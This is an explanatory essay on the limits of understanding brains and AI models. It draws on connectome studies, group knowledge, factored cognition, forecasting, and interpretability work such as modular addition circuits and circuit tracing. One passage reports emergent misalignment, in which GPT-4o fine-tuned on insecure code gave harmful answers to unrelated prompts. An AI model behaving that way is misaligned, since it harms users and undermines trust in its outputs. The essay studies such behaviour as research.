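Predictions from wiring were poor for the worm, with 302 neurons, and good for the fly, with more than 139,000, so these cases don't show that brains get steadily harder to understand as they get bigger. But the tests were very different. Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons, while Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about circuits they had chosen because scientists already knew their inputs and outputs.

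The best evidence for a compact explanation comes from the fly's visual system. Lappalainen and colleagues treated it as 721 copies of the same small circuit, one for each point in the central part of the fly's view. This reduces the description from 1.5 million connections to the roughly 2,100 in one copy, plus 734 other numbers. The same kind of reduction replaced 10¹⁶ tests with 200 in the calculator example.

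The simulation of the whole fly brain has a single adjustable number and a two-line rule for each neuron, but it also needs a list of which neurons connect and how strongly. Its account of feeding is much shorter. Of the 127,400 simulated neurons, 455 responded to the strongest taste of sugar. Of these, 47 could trigger feeding on their own, and only 14 of the 47 were also needed for it, which is few enough for a person to study.

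The rest of the fly's brain may divide up in a similar way. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) used the wiring to model how activity spreads, and found that small, independent groups of neurons describe it best. In the model, stimulating one group had little effect on the others. A map of the fly's entire nervous system, described in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, also points to local circuits that work together without central control. But short chains of connections link almost any two neurons in the fly's brain. Nobody has yet tested the independent groups by stimulating them in living flies. If chemicals carry many signals between groups, as they do between neurons in the worm, the groups may be less independent than the wiring suggests.

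The mouse results are evidence of a different kind of regularity, which is that the visual cortex follows similar rules in different mice. Otherwise, a core trained on eight mice would not have worked so well for others. But the core learned these rules in a form that nobody can read.

It is hard to draw conclusions about people from these findings, because the human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's and nobody has mapped all its connections. Mineault points out that fly brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas learning shapes much of what the mammalian cortex does. Scientists might therefore reach Hayek's "explanation of the principle" for human brains and still need an enormous amount of detail to predict what one person will do.

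## Whether a group can understand what none of its members does

Nobody can study every part of a human brain or a large AI model alone, but many people can share the work. Suppose 10,000 specialists each studied a different part of a model and together covered all of it. Perhaps none of them could explain how the whole model worked, but some philosophers would say that the group understood it.

### Dividing a trillion weights among 10,000 people

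*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human thought and behaviour run at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A fast typist copies two words a second, or about ten letters. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist handles about ten bits a second. Other skills give similar figures. One champion memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, which is about 18 bits a second. Another memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, which is about five bits a second.

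These rates include only information that affects the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not. The senses gather about a billion bits a second, and people act on almost none of it.

A network with a trillion weights of 8 bits each contains 8 trillion bits. At 10 bits a second, one person would need about 25,000 years to read it once. If 10,000 people took equal shares, they could finish in about two and a half years without sleep, or about eleven years working ordinary weeks.

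The time one person would need depends on how fast they take in information. Zheng and Meister also list 28 to 45 bits a second for reading English, which would cut the time to between 5,600 and 9,000 years. But weights look more like random digits than English, and at the rate for memorising binary digits, one person would need about 50,000 years. One person could not finish in a lifetime at any of these rates, but a large organisation might.

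Even after reading every share, the group would not know how the shares affect one another. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and the result by another. Ines has read only the first weight, 2, and Tom has read only the second, −3. Until they talk, neither can say whether a larger input gives a larger output.

Talking is also slow. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, compared 17 languages and found that speech conveys about 39 bits a second in all of them. This rate is the information in a syllable multiplied by the number of syllables a second (CNRS, *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*). A language with 5 bits per syllable therefore needs about eight syllables a second, and one with 8 bits needs about five. Zheng and Meister estimate only 13 bits a second for following a spoken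 presentation, because they assume slower speech and discount what listeners could have guessed.

The 10,000 shares form about 50 million pairs (10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2). If every pair of readers talked for an hour, each reader would spend 9,999 hours talking, or about five years of full-time work. Even if one reader spoke for the whole hour, at 39 bits a second they would convey only about 140,000 bits, less than a five-thousandth of one share. Some effects may depend on three shares at once, and there are about 167 billion ways to choose three. Computers could exchange the numbers much faster, but people would still be limited by how fast they can take in the results.

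One objection is that understanding never requires reading every weight. An engineer can explain how a calculator adds without looking at each transistor, and a model of the fly's visual system needs only one small circuit, repeated 721 times. Zheng and Meister give reasons to expect similar savings in the human brain. The retina's many millions of neurons fall into only about 100 types, spread evenly across the field of view. They also estimate that the brain's synapses could store about 50 terabytes, while the genome and a hundred years of non-stop learning at 10 bits a second would together supply only about 5 gigabytes.

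If everything particular to a brain came from those two sources, it would have a description about ten thousand times smaller than its synapses allow. One person would need about 127 years to read 5 gigabytes, but 10,000 people could divide it up and finish in under five days. The estimate leaves out chance differences in how each brain grows, and it doesn't provide a way to find the shorter description.

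The objection is right that the reading time does not set a minimum for understanding. But the calculation shows that people are unlikely to understand a large network by dividing its raw numbers among themselves. They would have to find parts whose effects on one another are simple enough to discuss.

### Does the group understand, or only its members?

In his 1985 article *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors. The experiment needed so many specialists that no single author could have carried it out or checked all of it. Hardwig thought that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, by trusting others who have it, or only the group knows it and each author should say "we know" instead of "I know". He also argued that trusting an expert is often more rational than working things out for oneself.

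Trust works better for passing on knowledge than for passing on understanding. A patient whose doctor tells her that aspirin reduces clotting knows that it does, but she may have no idea how. If Hardwig's authors understood the whole experiment, trust alone does not explain how they did.

Some philosophers deny that groups have mental states of their own. In the 1970s Anthony Quinton argued that when people say what a group believes or wants, they are talking indirectly about its members. On this view, if none of the 10,000 specialists understands the model, the group does not understand it either.

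Habgood-Coote and Tanswell (2023), in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, distinguish three things that "the group knows" can mean:

- **Distributive:** every member knows it.
- **Collective:** the group is itself an agent, with something like intentions and desires, and this agent knows it.
- **Cumulative:** the members know different parts, which add up to the whole.

They give the example that NASA knows how to build a space shuttle. A programmer knows how to design the software, a chemist knows how to make the fuel, and nobody needs to know everything. This example is compatible with much of what Quinton says, because each piece of the knowledge belongs to some member.

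But a group can have all the parts and still lack the answer. Before Ines and Tom talk, they know both weights between them but cannot say what a larger input does. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell therefore also require some members to know how the parts fit together.

A well-organised group might meet the definition of full understanding used here by passing each question to the right people and combining their replies. A follower of Quinton could accept that the group gives correct explanations and still say that nobody understands them. This lack of understanding would matter a great deal to someone who wants to grasp how a mind works, but less to a company that needs a correct answer about its AI system, as long as someone can tell whether the answer is correct.

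Charlesworth's theorem does not settle this dispute, because it shows only that any group will fail on a question about a program that contradicts the group.

### A proof that nobody has read in full

The best-studied example of knowledge spread across many people is a mathematical result, the classification of finite simple groups. "Group" here is a mathematical term, unrelated to groups of people. For example, you can turn a wheel with twelve evenly spaced marks by any whole number of marks. Two turns in a row amount to another turn, and you can undo every turn. The twelve possible turns, counting no turn at all, form a group.

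Mathematicians can break this group down into smaller ones, much as 12 breaks down into 2 × 2 × 3. They call a group simple if it can't be broken down this way. The turns of a wheel with seven marks form a simple group. By the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of three families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

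The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills 10,000 to 15,000 pages, in about 500 articles by more than 100 mathematicians, as Remmert and Waldecker report in *Big mathematics* (2026). According to Ronald Solomon, one of the main contributors, no one person has read all of it.

The articles use many difficult techniques, and nobody had mastered them all. This was a bigger obstacle than their length, since someone who read ten pages a day would finish 15,000 pages in about four years. Daniel Gorenstein, who coordinated the later work, admitted in a review that he had not read one long argument by John Walter in complete detail. In a 1981 interview he said that neither he nor the referee could follow the proof.

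In 1972 Gorenstein presented a plan for dividing the work. It supposes that the list of simple groups is incomplete, takes the smallest group missing from it, and splits the possibilities for this group into cases. The proof is complete once mathematicians have ruled out every case. People could each work on a single case. Contributors told Remmert and Waldecker that the plan had seemed good but completely unrealistic at the time, yet progress over the next four years was surprisingly quick.

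Mathematics suits this kind of division because a long proof can establish a short result. In the early 1960s Walter Feit and John Thompson took 255 pages to prove their odd order theorem. It implies that a finite simple group has an even number of elements unless it is a cyclic group with a prime number of elements. Anyone working on another case could use that result without reading the proof. The readers of the trillion weights would have to discover such short results before they could share them.

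This way of working relies on each result being correct. The articles contain many mistakes. Group theorists call a mistake a "local error" if an expert could easily correct it without changing the result, but critics may reasonably ask how anyone can tell that an error is local before correcting it. When a colleague asked Thompson to imagine that St Peter would not let him into heaven until he found a simple group that everyone had missed, Thompson said he would have "no chance".

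Group theorists also argued that so many people had worked on the problem, from so many directions, that someone would have noticed a serious mistake. Gorenstein announced that the proof had been complete since 1981. But one large case, the "quasithin" groups, depended on unpublished and incomplete work until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a full treatment of about 1,000 pages in 2004. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell conclude that group theorists in 1980 may have had good reason to think the proof had no serious errors, but could not have known it. The argument that someone would have noticed a mistake is stronger today if people have kept looking, because they have had longer to find one.

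Habgood-Coote and Tanswell think the mathematicians between them knew the whole proof in 2004. They assume that everyone who contributed understood their own part, but accept that there may have been parts that nobody still alive understood. Perhaps a dozen people at most ever had a fairly detailed view of how the proof fitted together.

A group can also lose its understanding even if its papers survive. "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget," Smith said in 2015. He and others worry that younger mathematicians will not know how to repair errors in the proof or connect its articles. Gorenstein and two colleagues began a second proof partly for this reason. They expected it to take 3,000 to 4,000 pages, and eight of an estimated eleven volumes had appeared by the time Habgood-Coote and Tanswell wrote about it. So one very determined person may eventually be able to study the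 knowledge that 100 people built up.

### Judging an argument one piece at a time

A mathematician working on one case could still read a colleague's article or ask about it. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested a much stricter division of labour, called factored cognition, in which each person sees one small part of a problem and nobody puts the parts together. This approach could let people check work that is too large for any of them to follow. It is related to proposals for debate between AI systems, although the judge in those proposals usually sees the whole debate.

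In each trial, an expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true, or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. Whether or not the claim was true, the expert then built a case for it from smaller claims, each with short quotations from the review. Another expert chose quotations that counted against the case.

The judges had not read the review. Some saw only the main claim and the smaller claims, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if the smaller ones were. Others saw one of the smaller claims and its quotations. At least four people judged each step, and Ought counted the main claim as true only if every step passed.

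Without any evidence, people correctly judged whether a claim was true or false in 20 of 51 cases, no better than chance. With the two-level arguments, which had about four steps on average, the best result was 34 correct out of 49. The judges accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. This is encouraging because Ought cared most about avoiding the acceptance of false claims, although rejecting every claim would have got 25 right.

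The result also depended on how Ought combined the judges' estimates, and Ought chose the best-performing rule after seeing the answers. Under that rule, a step passed if even its most sceptical judge gave it at least about a 23 per cent chance of being correct. Under another reasonable rule, the judges accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones, so they were right about only 28 of the 49 claims. Judges who saw the same step often disagreed widely.

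Ought examined these 21 mistakes to find their causes. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations described them as "rich kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit. The rest of the review suggested that they were older and mentioned that one was a college graduate, but these clues were too scattered for the opposing expert to fit into a quotation of about 200 characters. Anyone who had read the whole review would have seen the mistake.

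In another case, the smaller claims showed that a reviewer was glad a film was reaching audiences although China had banned it. The main claim was that he was glad its *political statement* was reaching them, but he was actually pleased about its artistic treatment of history. The judges did not notice that evidence about the political statement was missing, and the opposing expert had no quotation to show them that it was. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims they accepted.

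True claims failed for similar reasons. For example, a paragraph describing a film's scenes may show that the reviewer admires it, even if he doesn't say so in any one sentence. But the experts' mistakes in choosing claims and evidence contributed to eight of the 12 rejections, and better preparation might have prevented them.

A film review takes a few minutes to read, so the difficulty came from dividing the task rather than from its size. The result is still only weak evidence against factored cognition, because Ought used small arguments and untrained judges. Ought suggested breaking the arguments into simpler steps and letting the opposing expert explain objections in words, but had not tried either.

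Longer arguments would also be more likely to be rejected even when they were sound. Suppose judges correctly approve a sound step 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes on different steps are unrelated. They would then approve every step of a sound four-step argument 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), but every step of a 100-step argument less than once in 30,000 times. For the longer argument to have an even chance, judges would have to be right about each step 99.3 per cent of the time. Having more judges check each step would reduce careless mistakes, but would not help with a step that misleads nearly everyone.

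### How well experts predict

A group that understood a system should be able to predict the system's behaviour. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues published a neuroscience test called BrainBench. They took summaries of recent experiments and made a second version of each, with different but plausible results. They asked 171 neuroscientists which version was real. The experts were right about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Language models averaged 81 per cent, and the researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the summaries.

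The models had learned from far more papers than any neuroscientist could read. They may have picked up patterns spread across the literature that no single expert knows. But they gave no explanation that people could check, so neuroscientists did not understand the brain any better.

The 63 per cent figure is for experts answering separately. If nine experts voted, each with a 63 per cent chance of being right on every question and with unrelated mistakes, the majority would be right about 79 per cent of the time, which is nearly as good as the models. In practice, experts in a field read the same papers and tend to make the same mistakes, so voting would probably improve accuracy by less.

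Social scientists did poorly in a harder test. In a study published in 2023, the Forecasting Collaborative gave teams of them past data on American society and asked for monthly forecasts for the following year, on topics including political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias. The forecasts of the 86 teams in the first round were, on average, no more accurate than simple statistical methods, such as extending a trend, or than the combined forecasts of about 800 members of the public. Teams did better if they had studied the topic before, came from several disciplines and used simple models. The year began in the spring of 2020, so the pandemic may have made it unusually hard to predict.

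Experts on AI have mostly predicted too little progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave it 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

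An AI model's behavior has also surprised researchers. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the model then gave harmful responses to prompts unrelated to programming, which is called emergent misalignment. Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, who led the work, reported that these researchers found the real results highly surprising. Mixing real and invented results was a sensible precaution, because people who already know how an experiment turned out tend to think they would have expected it. But the researchers only rated how surprising each result was and didn't give it a probability in advance, so the survey cannot show how far wrong they would have been.

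Researchers found explanations for this behaviour only after it had appeared, too late to give a warning. One team found that it could produce or remove much of the behaviour in another model by changing that model's activity along a single direction. This explanation may help people predict similar cases.

### A correct score and an unexpected answer

Forecasting a model's test score is very different from predicting what the model will do in a given case. Experts might correctly forecast that a model will get 900 of 1,000 questions right, but they may have no idea which 100 it will get wrong. There are more than 10¹³⁹ possible sets of 100. Similarly, an insurer can estimate how many houses in a city will burn down next year but cannot say which.

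People can often forecast a score by extending a trend, without knowing anything about how the model works, so better forecasts would be little evidence that the experts understood the model. The failed forecasts are also limited evidence that the experts didn't understand it, because someone could understand today's models well and still not foresee how much money companies would spend on the next ones or what new training methods they would invent.

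BrainBench comes closer to testing predictions about particular cases, since each question is about one experiment. But each question offers only two possible results, and a scientist planning an experiment has to think of the possibilities herself. The emergent misalignment survey also listed the possibilities, and without that list most researchers might never have thought to ask whether training on insecure code would change a model's answers about other subjects.

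Anyone with access to a model can find out how it answers a particular question by running it, without understanding it or needing a group's help. A company deciding whether to release the model also needs to know how it will respond to questions nobody has thought to ask.

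## How much of a trained network has been explained

Unlike neuroscientists studying a brain, the developers of a language model can inspect and change any part of it. Yet as *Impossibility of neuroscience and illusion of resolution* points out, even with this access, no one knows how a language model's abilities arise from its weights. This suggests that lack of access is not the main obstacle to understanding brains. Researchers have explained very small networks much more fully.

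### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 60 + 70 is 130, so the correct answer is 17. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It quickly memorised those, but needed about 10,000 passes through them before it got the other sums right.

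Nanda and colleagues worked out its method from the weights. The method can be pictured as a set of round dials, each with 113 evenly spaced marks. On the first dial, each number sits 14 marks further round than the number before it. The number 60 sits at mark 49, because 60 × 14 = 840, which is seven full turns and 49 marks. Similarly, 70 sits at mark 76. Adding 49 and 76 gives 125, which is one full turn and 12 marks, and 17 also sits at mark 12.

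One dial isn't enough, because some wrong answers are close to the right one. For example, 25 is at mark 11. The network therefore uses five dials, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks. On each dial, it scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's mark and the mark for the sum. The cosine is 1 if the marks coincide, 0 if they are a quarter-turn apart and −1 if they are opposite. The table shows the scores of three possible answers to 60 + 70, counting all the dials equally (the real network gives them slightly different weights).

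| Step of the dial | Score for 17 | Score for 18 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The network stores each position as the sine and cosine of an angle. According to Nanda and colleagues, it then combines the two positions using rules from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

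The network has more than 200,000 weights, but this explanation uses only five step sizes and a few formulas to account for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five dials made the network much worse, while removing everything else from its scores made them more accurate. However, 79 of the 512 neurons did not closely follow the pattern of a single dial. Someone with this explanation can still predict the network's answers and say why it gives them, which is close to full understanding.

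*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) adds a mathematical account of why training leads simple networks to this kind of solution.

### Do similar networks use the same method?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that a small change in a network's design can lead it to a different method. They called the method of adding angles the Clock. To add 3 to 10 on an ordinary clock face, for example, you add their angles, 90 and 300 degrees. The total is 390 degrees, which is 30 degrees past a full turn, or 1 o'clock.

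To add angles this way, the network must multiply numbers that depend on its inputs. It can do this with attention, the part of a language model that moves information between words. Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention in some networks so that it could not multiply, and those networks seemed to use a different method, which the researchers called the Pizza. This method finds the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers on the clock face. The pairs 10 and 3, 12 and 1, and 5 and 8 all add up to 1 on a clock, and their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, so the network can determine the answer from that line.

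The Pizza method fails when the numbers are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 3 and 9, although the sums are different. The networks compensated for this by using several circles, so that numbers opposite each other on one were closer together on another. In a network that added numbers up to 58, one circle alone gave the right answer 32.8 per cent of the time, and three together gave it 91.4 per cent of the time.

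Two later papers dispute that these are different methods. For *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one of each kind. In both, the neurons' inputs formed the disc of midpoints that the Pizza method predicts. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results, and the paper concludes that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

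*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team, argues that all these networks share a more general strategy. Each dial narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that sit close together on it, such as 9, 17 and 25 on the first dial above, and only the right answer scores well on every dial.

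If they are right, the best-known explanation of a trained network is wrong about the middle step, where the network combines the two numbers. The explanation's account of the circles and the final scoring would still hold, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a "robust empirical regularity" across many studies. Tests by Nanda and colleagues showed that their explanation predicts the network's scores well, but two methods that give nearly the same scores can both pass such tests. Researchers were still arguing about this nearly three years later, although the network does arithmetic that a child could learn and they had every number in it.

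### From neurons to features to a graph

Large language models are harder to explain because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common theory is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how Anthropic deals with this:

1. Researchers train a second network to reproduce the output of the model's neurons using a much larger set of units, called features. A penalty during training keeps most features inactive, so that only around a hundred are active on any one word.
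2. They label each feature by reading passages in which it is active. One might respond to mentions of Texas, for example.
3. For a single prompt, they draw a graph of the active features and how much each adds to the others. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 2, and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a strength of 1.5, it adds 2 × 1.5 = 3 to that feature.
4. A program removes the less important features. This typically leaves a tenth of them and loses 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph explained.
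5. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers group similar features by hand. They then change some of them in the original model to see whether the effects match the graph.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, using 30 million features. They used it to show how the model adds 36 and 59. In another example, they asked the model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore did more than recall a memorised sentence, although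 the graph also showed a weaker direct path from Dallas to Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their examples from those successes, and even in those cases they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

The method also leaves gaps by design. The features never reproduce the model's activity exactly, so the graphs include "error nodes" for the difference, and nobody can interpret these nodes. When the researchers didn't correct these errors in a smaller test model, the best set of features predicted the same next word as the original only half the time. The graphs also take the model's attention as given, so they show what information moved between words but not why it moved.

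Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the work.

Each graph explains one word of one answer. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, a trained reader usually has a clear overall picture of a graph after one or two hours. At that rate, a 500-word answer would take 500 to 1,000 hours. Some mechanisms recur across many prompts, which would save time, but full understanding also has to cover prompts nobody has tried.

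### Networks trained to be easier to read

Another approach is to train a network to be simpler inside from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of a network's weights to be zero. In the most extreme cases, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

They trained the networks on computer code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while leaving it able to do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

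The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, attention finds the opening mark and copies its type. The circuit could do the task with the rest of the network switched off, and removing only the circuit badly damaged performance.

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages them over all the symbols so far. Gao and colleagues inferred from this that long lists should cause mistakes. Two opening brackets among ten symbols give an average of 0.2, but among 100 symbols they give only 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among ten. The network did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. The researchers had used their explanation to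 predict a mistake on inputs unlike those they had used to develop it.

Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits in this detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. The networks are also very inefficient. Gao and colleagues have struggled to keep them readable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights, and think networks of this kind are unlikely ever to match the best models. They have tried training a sparse network alongside an ordinary one as a readable substitute for it, but the results are preliminary.

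*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse networks one by one, but cannot do this for ordinary networks.

Training can therefore produce a network in which some behavior has a compact explanation. Researchers do not yet know whether this is true of the models that companies already use.

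### Should researchers still aim for a full explanation?

Some researchers still want to explain a trained network completely. Gao and colleagues write that their ultimate goal is to "fully understand the computations of a model mechanistically". Lindsey and colleagues also want to reverse engineer models, though they compare their work to biology, where simple evolutionary principles have produced extremely intricate organisms.

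Others have lowered their aims. Neel Nanda, who did most of the work on the addition network, went on to lead Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In late 2025 the team said it would concentrate on partial tools that answer practical questions instead of trying to reverse engineer whole models. For example, a developer may not need to explain a whole model to find out whether it is using a particular piece of information.

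A third group thinks the original goal was a mistake. *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*, a May 2025 commentary by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, argues that systems this complex cannot be reduced to mechanisms people can follow.

Lindsey and colleagues offer some evidence for this view, though they don't share it. They write that a faithful description of the model's mechanisms apparently requires an "overwhelmingly large causal graph", even for fairly simple prompts. But a poor choice of units can make a simple process look complicated. A list of what each of the 512 neurons in the addition network does would be long and confusing, while the description in terms of circles is short. Lindsey and colleagues doubt that their features are the best units in the long run, so the size of their graphs is weak evidence about how short the best explanation could be.

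### Cheng's argument from expert systems

In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) claims to prove that a full explanation is impossible. If people could fully explain a language model, he argues, they could write readable rules that describe its behaviour on every input. Those rules would amount to an expert system, a type of program that engineers in the 1980s built from if–then rules after interviewing specialists. Expert systems are much weaker than language models, so he concludes that no such rules can exist.

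The step about expert systems is the weak one. The history shows that the rules people wrote from interviews were too weak, but it doesn't show that every set of rules would be, including rules that researchers might find by studying a successful network. The experiments on introspection suggest that specialists often cannot say how they do something, but researchers don't have to rely on a network's own account.

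The addition network is a small counterexample, because people can read its rules, and those rules reproduce its ability to add. Cheng could fairly reply that programmers already knew how to make a computer add numbers or match quotation marks. The best-explained abilities so far are all of this kind. A stronger counterexample would be a full explanation of how a network does something that nobody knew how to program, such as writing a good essay.

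Cheng also argues that human language and logic use separate concepts, whereas networks work with continuous quantities, so any description must lose something. He says that no geometric concept exactly fits the shape of a watermelon. But mathematics routinely describes continuous quantities, and the explanation of the addition network uses sines and cosines. A sufficiently long formula could describe the watermelon to any desired accuracy. The difficulty would be its length, so the question is again whether a short description exists.

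He cites a more relevant result, a 2025 theorem that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must be wrong for some inputs. This limits how much anyone can shorten a complete explanation. But a network with many weights may still be simple if a short program can reproduce what it does, and the theorem does not establish how simple today's models are in that sense.

### Does Gödel's theorem stop a model explaining itself?

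Cheng says that language models cannot explain themselves because Gödel's theorem shows that a sufficiently complex formal system "cannot fully describe itself from within". This misstates the theorem, which is about what a consistent system can prove. Gödel's proof depends on such a system being able to describe itself. He gave every formula a code number, so that statements about numbers could also be statements about the system's own formulas and proofs. Some computer programs, called quines, print their own complete text. The theorem also applies only to systems that never contradict themselves, and language models often do contradict themselves.

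Cheng extends the argument to people and models working together, saying that two systems that cannot explain themselves will not overcome the limit by combining. But one might explain the other even if neither could explain itself, and a person who studies a language model is not studying herself. Charlesworth's theorem implies that the team would have its own blind spots, but these need not concern how the model works.

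His remaining objection is that if a larger model explains a smaller one, someone must then explain the larger one. That matters to anyone who wants every model explained, but people can still understand the smaller one, because they can test an explanation without knowing how the larger model works. Swapping Texas for California would have produced "Sacramento" whether a person or an AI had suggested the experiment.

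Cheng accepts that partial explanations are useful for finding dangerous gaps in people's knowledge of a model, so in practice his position is close to that of the researchers who have settled for partial tools.

### Using AI to explain AI

People cannot do all this work by hand. At one minute per feature, one person would need about 250 years of full-time work to label the 30 million features used for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nanda and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers would probably need to automate their methods to deal with larger models.

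Labelling features is a good task for AI because it divides into small, separate jobs. To label a feature, an AI needs to read only some passages in which the feature is active, so it may not have to be as large or capable as the model it is studying. A program can also test a label by using it to predict whether the feature will be active in new passages.

The next stage is to combine features into an explanation. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, manual analysis still limits this stage. The post describes a program that tries related prompts, records how the features respond and groups those that behave alike. The program was tested on only two examples, both about capital cities. By one measure, about 53 per cent of the influence on the model's answer passed through the features in the resulting graphs, and the rest passed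 through error nodes. Automating the analysis does not make those errors easier to interpret.

People also have to check the results of automation. Suppose an AI labels all 30 million features, and people check a random sample of 1,000 and find 50 mistakes. They can estimate that about 5 per cent of the labels, or 1.5 million, are wrong, but they don't know which ones. An explanation that depends on a wrong label could be badly misleading. People can reduce this risk by testing the explanations they most need to rely on, as Lindsey and colleagues did by changing features in the original model.

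Even a correct explanation may be too long for anyone to follow. Lindsey and colleagues call interpretability "ultimately a human project", and found their own graphs of little use without a carefully designed display. AI may be able to find a short explanation that people have missed, and people could then learn it like any other theory. But if the shortest correct explanation has a million steps, AI could still use it to answer questions about the model, while people would have to judge the answers without following the reasoning.

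## Building and checking AI that no one fully understands

People brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. They could improve a recipe by trial and error because they could taste the result. Developers can likewise train an AI model without understanding it, but checking the result is harder when the model does work they could not do themselves.

### Can people build what they cannot model?

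Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that nobody will ever build an AI with general intelligence equal to a human's. In simplified form, their argument runs as follows:

1. The only way to engineer such an AI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
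4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.

Landgrebe and Smith compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine and say that engineers will never build an AI that matches even a crow. Their 2025 second edition keeps the core argument and also applies it to language models such as ChatGPT.

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) replies that Landgrebe and Smith confuse two claims in the third step: that mathematicians currently have no way to model complex systems fully, and that no such method can exist. They need the second claim and liken it to the unsolvability of the halting problem, but Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book. They cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought the necessary advance would never come, but these opinions don't prove that it is impossible.

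Rapaport also rejects the first step, because an AI only has to get results within the range of human ability, by any method. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said in 1977, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly."

Landgrebe and Smith argue that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail, because its predictions drift from reality exponentially fast. This drift is a serious problem for predicting what a particular person will say next month, but it matters much less for building an intelligent machine. A weather simulation also drifts from the real weather within a few weeks, but it keeps producing realistic storms.

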